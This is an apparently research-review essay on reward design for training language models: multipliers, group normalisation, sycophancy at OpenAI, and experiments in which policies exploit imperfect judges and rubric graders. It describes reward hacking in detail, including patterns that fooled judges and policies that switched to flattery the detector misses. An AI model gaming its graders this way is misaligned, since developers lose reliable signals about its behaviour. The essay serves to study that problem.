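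To test whether a changing weight worked better than a fixed one, they also trained policies with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the multiplier did, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is reasonable evidence for the multiplier, though a finer search between 0.5 and 5 might have narrowed the gap.

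Over three rounds of training, harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the team's own test prompts. The multiplier accounts for only part of the drop, because each round also used new human judgements, and the last two added prompts from people who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

When a limit applies to the average cost, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of +8, the average is −0.1, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of its answers are seriously harmful. Counting flags avoids this. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) uses costs of 0 or 1, so the limit is the share of answers that may break the rule.

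λ responds to the share of answers that are flagged, not the share that are flawed. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of sound answers and the developer sets a limit of 1%. Even a policy with no flawed answers would exceed the limit, so λ would keep rising until the policy avoided sound answers that the detector flags. The limit therefore has to allow for false positives. With the error rates used earlier (90% recall and 2% false positives), a developer who wants flaws in no more than 0.5% of answers should set the limit at about 2.4% flagged.

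Multipliers can also make training unstable. If the policy takes a long time to learn to avoid a flaw, λ can grow very large and cause extreme updates. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prevents this by rescaling the multipliers and the weight of the main reward so that they add up to 1. Multipliers can also stay high for too long after the policy has met its limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports this problem with one method of bounding multipliers, and uses a simple cap instead. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary RLHF, because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time.

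*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises a more theoretical objection. The usual mathematical guarantee covers only the average of the policies that training passes through, and averaging them isn't practical for a large model, so the final policy could break the limit. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit, but someone then has to choose the size of that penalty. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF keeps the constraint but replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

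Developers can use different methods for different detectors. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines both methods in one reward, with fixed weights for goals that can be traded off and multipliers for goals that must reach a required level. An invented nursing career might justify a strict limit, while slightly too much warmth might need only a small fixed penalty.

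A developer can limit the learned score as well. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on everyday dialogue with two automatic rewards. As either reward rose, a separate measure of quality first improved and then got worse. The turning points moved when the two rewards were combined, so a developer can't find them by testing each reward alone. The researchers used the turning points as targets, with multipliers that raise a reward's weight when the reward is below its target and lower the weight when the reward is above it. For a reward model that gives flattery high scores, such a target would work much like the cap on learned scores described earlier.

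### What group normalisation does to a weight

GRPO can cancel a weight completely. Suppose a prompt has eight answers with the same learned score R, and a detector with weight w flags one of them. The flagged answer gets R − w, and the mean is R − w/8. The flagged answer is 7w/8 below the mean, and the standard deviation is √7 × w/8, so

advantage = −(7w/8) / (√7 × w/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The weight has disappeared. A penalty of 0.01 has the same effect as a penalty of 100, and each of the other seven answers gets +0.38. (These figures use the population standard deviation. Programs that use the sample version give −2.47, again for any weight.)

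Real answers rarely have identical learned scores, and when the scores differ, the weight matters again. In the table below, the learned scores in a group of eight answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the flagged answer's learned score equals the group's mean. The last column shows how much a one-point lead in the learned score raises an answer's advantage.

| Weight | Advantage of the flagged answer | Value of one point of learned score |
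|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −1.86 | 0.71 |
| 10 | −2.53 | 0.29 |
| 100 | −2.64 | 0.03 |

Raising the weight from 10 to 100 hardly increases the penalty, but it removes most of the learned score's remaining influence. The policy then learns almost nothing from that group about which of the seven unflagged answers is best. If the flag is a false positive, the policy mostly learns to avoid an answer that doesn't have the flaw.

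Girgis and colleagues analyse the same effect for multipliers. When the rewards are added first and normalised afterwards, the weight that actually applies to a detector is

effective weight = λ × (standard deviation of the detector's flags) / (standard deviation of the total reward)

The total is in the denominator, so changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of all the other components. The numerator depends on how often the detector flags an answer. The standard deviation of the detector's output is 0.5 when it flags half the group, 0.33 when it flags one answer in eight, and zero when it flags all or none.

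Group Reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a method from Liu and colleagues, normalises each reward separately, multiplies it by its weight, and then adds up the results. It then rescales these sums across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. In the example with eight equal answers, the flagged one gets −2.65 × w with GDPO before the rescaling, so a smaller weight means a smaller penalty relative to the other prompts in the batch.

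Liu and colleagues illustrate a second benefit with an example of two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer fails both checks, GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one.

GDPO was tested by training small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for correct format. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of answers in the correct format was 80.7% and 76.3%, averaged over five runs. With a simpler fix, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, no answers had the correct format. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, also uses GDPO.

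Normalising each reward separately doesn't stop a policy from favouring the easier one. Liu and colleagues recommend a gate for this problem. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in under 4,000 tokens, and lowered the weight on length in steps from 1 to 0.25. With either method, the share of overlong answers on AIME hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. Avoiding compliments is probably as easy as keeping answers short, so a modest change to a praise detector's weight might have just as little effect.

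When the gate granted the length reward only for correct answers, AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased overlong answers, as expected.

Girgis and colleagues combined separate normalisation with multipliers. One of their tests used a language model that plans routes for a car, with limits on collisions, on leaving the drivable area and on driving in the wrong direction. When they added the rewards together before normalising them, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still broke the limit. With separate normalisation, compliance improved within about 1,000 steps. The overall driving score, from 0 to 1, was 0.774 on real scenes, against 0.743 with the rewards added first. Training with a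 reward that fell to zero after any serious violation, much like a veto, gave a score of 0.612, below the 0.651 before reinforcement learning.

They also trained models on school mathematics, with short answers as the main goal and correctness as a constraint. Their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 88.7% of problems, compared with 76.8% for GDPO and 73.1% for multipliers with rewards added before normalisation. Its answers were about twice as long as GDPO's. PPO with multipliers solved 89.1%, so group normalisation may have caused much of the problem that separate normalisation solves.

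These experiments all used rewards that a program can check reliably. None of them involved flattery or moralising, where the detector itself makes mistakes.

### Two cases at OpenAI

The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days, shows that a restraint on a flaw can weaken without anyone intending it. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals and says that their relative weights shape the models' behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

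Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To see how that can happen, suppose the primary signal scores a sycophantic answer 1 point below a candid one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 higher. With only one new signal, the candid answer still leads by 0.4. With both, the sycophantic answer leads by 0.2, even though the primary signal's weight hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights or say how it combines the signals.

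OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't reveal the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy evaluation in its launch process and decided to go ahead. A developer who adds a reward signal should therefore measure every flaw that the existing signals restrain, including flaws that seem unrelated to the new signal.

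To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored how sycophantic responses were in conversations that resembled real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic responses 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

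These are large reductions, and the figures from real conversations are more convincing than the offline scores because they don't depend on a fixed set of messages. But OpenAI called the real-conversation figures preliminary, and GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the new reward. OpenAI doesn't say how it computed the sycophancy score, which behaviours the score covers or how much weight it had. It also doesn't say whether the same scoring method produced the test results. If it did, training wouldn't have penalised any kind of sycophancy that the method misses, and the tests wouldn't have counted it.

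## Why optimisation finds what the detectors miss

When a detector misses a flawed answer, that answer keeps its full score from the reward model, including anything the model adds for flattery. If a penalty removes one kind of flattery but the reward model still scores another kind above an honest answer, training moves towards the second kind.

### The best policy for three answers

The exact solution that Shapira and colleagues use for training with a KL penalty follows from a little calculus. Let π_ref be the reference policy and β the price of moving away from it, so that a small β means strong optimisation. (Their β worked the other way round.) Written out as sums over the possible answers y, the quantity to maximise is

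Σ π(y) × R(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The probabilities have to add up to 1, and a multiplier μ enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability is zero:

R(y) − β × [ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] + μ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains this short derivation. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the starting belief and the reward as the evidence.

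Suppose a user asks for feedback on a weak business plan, and the policy has three possible answers. Answer A is plain criticism. Answer B opens with "What a brilliant plan!", which is on the detector's phrase list. Answer C says "Few founders see a market this clearly", which isn't on the list. The detector has a weight of 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Learned score | Reward with the detector |
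|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain criticism | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: listed flattery | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| C: unlisted flattery | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

At β = 0.5, the formula gives A a weight of 0.6 × e^2 = 4.43, B a weight of 0.3 × e^1.2 = 1.00, and C a weight of 0.1 × e^3 = 2.01. The total is 7.44, so the probabilities are 60%, 13% and 27%. The next table repeats this calculation for other values of β, with and without the detector. The reference policy produces listed flattery 30% of the time and flattery of either kind 40% of the time.

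| β | Listed flattery, no detector | All flattery, no detector | Listed flattery, with detector | All flattery, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 54% | 21% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 68% | 13% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 77% | 92% | 2% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 99.6% | 0.04% | 96% |

The detector is useful under moderate optimisation. At β = 0.5, it cuts flattery from 68% to 40%, the policy's starting rate. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, it cuts flattery only from 99.6% to 96%. Detected flattery falls from 89% to 0.04%, so a developer who counted only flags would think the detector had almost eliminated flattery.

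Dividing the formula for C by the formula for A shows why:

π(C) / π(A) = π_ref(C) / π_ref(A) × e^((R(C) − R(A))/β)

This ratio doesn't depend on B, so no penalty on B can change it. At β = 0.1 the odds of C against A are about 25 to 1. Any probability that B loses goes to C and A at those odds, so even an infinite penalty on B would leave the probability of flattery at 96%.

The outcome depends on the reward model scoring the missed flattery above the honest answer. If C had a learned score of 0.9 instead of 1.5, the detector would cut flattery to about 7% at β = 0.1, even though it would still miss C every time. So a detector only has to cover the forms of a flaw that the learned score favours, but those are the forms that gave the developer a reason to write it.

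Rarity gives less protection than one might expect. C becomes more common than A once β falls below

(R(C) − R(A)) / ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(C))

which is 0.28 in the example. If C were a thousand times rarer in the reference policy, the threshold would be 0.057, so a β about five times smaller would be enough.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines precisely what it would mean for an imperfect reward to be safe to optimise. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. The two are hackable if some change of policy raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

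This standard is very demanding, because a proxy can rank every answer correctly and still fail it. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 10 and proxy rewards of 0, 9 and 10. A policy that gives the worst and best answers equally often averages 5 on both measures. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 9 on the proxy but only 1 in true value, so switching to it from the first policy greatly increases the proxy reward while greatly reducing the true value.

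Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is nearly universal. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. If the true reward ranks some policies in the set above others, an unhackable proxy must either rank all of them exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving every policy the same average reward. The result also holds for the set of near-optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones, since both contain open sets. For a single prompt, a proxy that ranks all policies as the true reward does must equal the true reward up to scale and a constant. A detector that fixes only some of a reward model's errors therefore leaves the reward hackable in this sense.

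The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. A language model has far fewer parameters than possible answers, so the set of policies it can represent may not contain an open set. For infinite policy sets without an open set, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows an unhackable simplification of the reward and one that doesn't.

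Skalse and colleagues showed that useful unhackable proxies do exist when the choice is among a finite number of policies, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition they gave. The original condition required only two policies that behave differently. But if the true reward ranks one of two policies higher, a proxy can only give the same ranking, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, the reverse, which makes it unsafe, or a tie, which makes it uninformative. The corrected condition requires at least three policies, whose behaviour doesn't all lie on one line.

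A hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked in practice. The definition covers any possible change of policy, including changes that training would never make, however little true reward is lost. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably too strict, and they noted in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually avoided reward hacking. They advise restricting the possible policies or limiting the optimisation.

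*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposed a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable if it is correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The business plan example meets this definition too. If plain criticism is worth 1 and flattery 0, the learned score alone has a correlation of −0.995 with true value among the reference policy's answers. Adding the detector raises the correlation to +0.33, so a developer who tested the new reward on a sample of answers before training would see a large improvement. But the policy that maximises the new reward always gives answer C, which is worth 0, while the reference policy averages 0.6.

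### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of loss in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early experiment at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised policies against these smaller models.

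The gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. It is back at its starting level when d is e, or about 2.7, times as large as at the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher.

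The KL penalty didn't improve this trade-off in their experiments. It made training stop earlier on the curve, but a policy at a given distance had the same gold score with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. But it fits the three-answer example, where a larger β reduces the shift towards flattery without changing which answer has the highest reward.

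Gao and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which a proxy fails. In the first, the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, but under fairly mild assumptions the true score still rises, more slowly than the proxy. If the noise and the true score have equal variance, the true score rises by about half a point for each point of proxy gain. In the second, optimisation reaches kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to this second failure.

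*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods with no separate reward model, finding that the same curve fits them when GPT-4's judgements are used as the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original paper found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. None of these curves shows which flaw a policy will adopt, which a developer needs to know when choosing the next detector to write.

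### Exposure predicts the first exploit

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it could consider every answer. In practice, training can reinforce an answer only if the policy happens to write it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded examples that the policy should produce per training step at the start:

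exposure = answers per step × propensity × rate of wrong acceptance

Propensity is how often the policy produces the pattern. In this experiment, a wrong acceptance meant that a language model judge marked a worthless answer as correct. Researchers who study such judges call this a false positive, but it corresponds to a flaw detector's false negative, because in both cases a bad answer gets a reward it shouldn't.

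The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge received the correct answer and checked whether the policy's answer matched it, and its verdict was the only reward. Each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO, with 256 answers per step and no KL penalty.

Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns that earlier research had found to fool such judges. They included a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, and a bare claim of authority: "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." Another was an assertion that the answer was correct and provable by "applying the following theorems", with no theorems given. Before training, the researchers tested each judge with all 14 patterns on 471 problems.

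By itself, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers, and three runs with the ordinary policy ended without exploitation. The researchers therefore planted the patterns during a short stage of supervised fine-tuning, where examples of each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the 2,000 examples. They rotated these shares between runs so that each pattern was rare in some runs and common in others. Together, the planted examples made up about a quarter of the data.

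The 36 main runs used seven judges, four for the core experiment and three held back to test whether the results carried over. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest rate of wrong acceptance in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in 2.

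Those 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent successes. The researchers therefore ran six more, each from its own policy, with just two patterns planted in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors would give different predictions. One of these runs had the following figures.

| Pattern | Propensity | Wrongly accepted | Exposure |
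|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 |
| Claim of proof by unnamed theorems | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 |

The second pattern fooled the judge more easily, but the policy wrote the first, a claim of authority, nearly four times as often, and it began exploiting that claim at step 60. In all six runs, the policy came to exploit the pattern it had been writing more often, and exploitation began within the window that the researchers had recorded beforehand.

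The rate of wrong acceptance is still informative by itself. Across the core runs, it ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. A judge's overall accuracy was a much worse guide. One judge, fine-tuned from another, was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. A newer judge with 35 billion parameters was hard to fool with most patterns but accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems.

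### Why exploitation came on hard prompts

Exploitation happened only on hard problems (those the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts), even though some patterns had high exposure on easy problems (those it solved five to seven times in eight).

Group normalisation probably explains much of this. On a hard problem, most of the answers in a group fail, so an accepted trick may be one of very few rewarded answers, which gives it a large advantage. Early in training, a rewarded answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted the tricks equally often on both, at 14.7%, so they weren't easier to fool on hard problems. However, the hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, and the researchers didn't compare training on hard and easy problems within a single source.

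Prompts could differ in a similar way when the reward includes a flaw detector. If good answers to a difficult personal question seldom score well, a compliment the detector misses might be the easiest way for an answer to outscore the others in its group. On a simple factual question, most answers already score well, so a compliment adds little. Nobody has tested this with flattery, so it is only a plausible extension of the result.

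### What happened when a rule blocked one pattern

In the four runs most relevant to hand-written detectors, Lyu and colleagues repeated an earlier run but used a rule to reject one pattern, as a detector with a veto would. The rules were unusually reliable. They had correctly classified all 6,123 labelled examples of the patterns and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions.

The policy found a pattern to exploit in all four runs. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had previously favoured a different pattern and did so again. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had previously favoured. The policy exploited another one instead, and exploitation started only 10 and 20 steps later.

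Exposure predicted three of the four winners, and the rate of wrong acceptance predicted none. In the fourth run, the researchers expected a fake system message to win, but the claim of authority won instead. The judge accepted the fake message on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of all the policy's answers, so the message brought almost no advantage. A pattern spreads only if it does better than the other answers in its group. A score that accounts for this also predicted the winners of three of the four masked runs, but it was better at separating exploited from unexploited patterns in the core runs.

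The short delays make sense once exposure is known. Over the main runs, exploitation began at roughly

step = 281 / exposure^1.03

so halving the exposure about doubles the time. Blocking the leading pattern therefore gains little time if the next one has nearly the same exposure. It could gain a great deal if the next one is much rarer or much harder to get past the judge. Without planted examples, no pattern's exposure could exceed 0.03, and the formula would put exploitation beyond step 10,000, though nobody has checked that it holds so far outside the measured range.

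Flattery doesn't have this protection. Human annotators found excessive praise in about half of GPT-5.4's responses on moral reasoning, so some wordings that a detector misses may already be common when training starts.

Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploit. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. This is consistent with the formula for the best policy, in which the main influence shifts from reference probability to reward as optimisation gets stronger. A developer who fixes only the most exposed gap may therefore see a rarer but more reliable exploit appear later in a long run.

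The experiment used only one small policy, one kind of task, 14 known patterns and planted examples. Larger policies may find tricks that nobody has listed. The patterns also replaced the whole answer, whereas a flattering sentence can appear alongside good advice. Still, developers routinely block patterns, and in this experiment even a nearly perfect rule redirected the policy within a few dozen steps.

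### Random and systematic errors

Every detector makes mistakes, yet many trained models have turned out well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that errors need not ruin training. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using unit tests as the reward, and corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed every result in a randomly chosen share of the groups of programs, so that passing programs counted as failing and failing programs counted as passing.

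With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially. These estimates are imprecise: the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues don't claim a general threshold.

Training still works because these errors largely cancel out. Reversing a group flips the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average update still points in the right direction, at 1 − 2p of its normal strength, or 60% when p = 0.2. The researchers drew new errors each time a prompt came up, so the policy had no pattern to learn. They say these experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

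Plesner and colleagues had mixed results with real language model judges. A judge with 30 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from actual tests. A judge with 4 billion parameters led to a best score of 0.704, and the real score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. That is consistent with the policy exploiting the smaller judge, but each result comes from a single run and they didn't identify an exploit.

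Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors. A random error has the same probability for every wrong answer (or every correct one), regardless of the text. A systematic error depends on the text, so the policy can learn to trigger it. The researchers trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added known kinds of error to an otherwise perfect check.

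| Error in the check | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final score |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

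The two words had different effects because the policy learned the style of answer that usually goes with each. With "Certainly", it started its answers politely and mostly still did the sum. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. A harmful pattern that was common at the start caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear. This fits the other experiment, where propensity was also important.

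The overall error rate predicted the training result poorly. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value instead of both, the check made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the errors now all pushed the policy in the same direction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also distinguishes random errors, which training is robust to, from systematic acceptance of wrong answers, which damages it. The paper looks for these systematic errors task by task in tests of computer code.

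In the business plan example, the phrase list catches all of B and none of C, so it misses 25% of the reference policy's flattery. A detector that misses 30% of flattery at random, whatever the wording, would give both B and C an average penalty of 0.7. At β = 0.1, the best policy flatters 17% of the time with the random detector and 96% with the phrase list, even though the random detector misses more at the start. A developer could also correct the random detector by raising its weight, but no weight would make the phrase list penalise C.

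A phrase list's errors are almost entirely systematic, because it misses an unlisted phrase every time. A grader makes both systematic and random errors. Averaging several verdicts reduces the random errors, but it doesn't help if the grader consistently fails to classify a certain kind of flattery as praise.

Systematic errors in the other direction, where a check punishes sound answers, seem less dangerous. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the check rejected every correct answer that a program identified as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, the other learned to fool the language check by repeating words, and both then improved at arithmetic. Similarly, a detector that wrongly flags "It's important to switch off the power" may only teach the policy to write "Switch off the power first". The harm is greater when a detector flags something users need, such as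 deserved praise for a student's proof, and no rewording avoids the flag.

Developers usually can't tell from the training rewards which kind of error they have. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the observations available during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. The reward rises and the number of flags falls whether the policy has stopped flattering users or has switched to flattery that the detector misses.

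## Exploits observed in training

Testing whether a rising reward means better answers requires a measure of the answers that is not part of the reward. Two groups used such measures in controlled experiments in 2026. One had stronger language models regrade a policy's answers throughout training, and the other planted a known bias in a grader and recorded when the policy began to use it. Companies that train commercial models have published less, but Moonshot AI and OpenAI have each described a side effect of their rewards.

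None of this work directly tests how a policy evades a flaw detector, so for now the evidence comes from related exploits. An ideal experiment would penalise flattery, moralising or false authority during training, then use a held-out detector or human readers to check whether the policy had reworded the flaw or moved it elsewhere in the answer. Mu and colleagues came close when they penalised judgmental refusals, but they measured refusal style with the same kind of grader that had supplied the reward.

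### Satisfying the wording of a criterion

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from Scale AI, has the most detailed measurements. The team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts in some runs and 19,800 science prompts in others. Each prompt had its own rubric. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, graded one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, graded another.

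Three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades never affected the reward. Because only the grader differed, any gap between their score and the one used for the reward came from disagreement about whether an answer met a criterion.

Every 25 steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader counted as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by importance, that all three panel models rejected. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. The measure is conservative because a credit that only two models reject doesn't count as exploitation.

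| Training grader and subject | Verdicts that wrongly gave credit before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise just because real improvement has stopped, since fewer of the new credits are then deserved. But scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, so the policy was also receiving more undeserved credit overall.

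Results were similar on HealthBench, which has physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The team repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model. The panel scored the larger models' answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

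The two graders performed much more similarly on an ordinary test, which used about 3,200 pairs of an answer and a criterion that medical experts had marked as pass or fail. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, measured here from 0 to 100, which gives equal weight to passes and fails. Yet over the training runs, GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrongful credits as GPT-OSS-120B. Lyu and colleagues had also found that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how easily a policy can exploit that judge.

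On the same test, the panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, not meaningfully better than GPT-OSS-120B, and their unanimous verdicts scored 80.5. Some of the credits they rejected in the GPT-OSS-120B runs may therefore have been deserved.

### How graders came to accept too little

The team had GPT-5.4 explain why credit was wrongly given in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three kinds of mistake were almost equally common. The examples in the table are invented.

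| What the grader accepted | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what the criterion required | 36.0% | Names the drug and gives the dose | Names only the drug |
| A point that the answer left unstated | 34.6% | Explains why children should avoid aspirin | Says only that they should avoid it |
| A related point, or just the right topic | 29.4% | Says to go to hospital within an hour | Says to see a doctor if symptoms persist |

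The most common mistake, at 32.9% of cases, was accepting a criterion when only one of its two required elements was present, even though the grading prompt explicitly told the model to reject a criterion if any part was missing.

The mix of mistakes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both graders and both subjects, so the policy doesn't seem to have found one clever phrase and repeated it. It may mostly have learned to write more, which gives a lenient grader more material to accept. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B.

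These rubrics contained only positive weights, so a lenient grader gave the policy points it hadn't earned. In a flaw detector, the same leniency can cause false positives. If the detector should flag an answer that "praises the user's work and exaggerates its quality", a grader that accepts the first half alone will flag deserved praise.

Evasion is a greater risk when a rule discourages a flaw by requiring its opposite. For example, a developer might try to discourage inflated feedback with the criterion "names a weakness of the plan and explains how serious it is". A lenient grader could pass a page of flattery that includes the sentence "Of course, no plan is perfect". The experiment didn't include such a rule, but both graders made this kind of mistake thousands of times.

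### When no criterion mentions the flaw

A better grader can't penalise a flaw that the rubric leaves out. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten side effects of a drug. An answer that lists all ten and invents three more gets full marks, even from a perfect grader.

The Scale AI team looked for this problem in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B by having the three panel models compare the trained policy's answers with those of the original model. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

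The judges who had no rubric also scored several qualities from 1 to 7. The table shows how the scores changed with training.

| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
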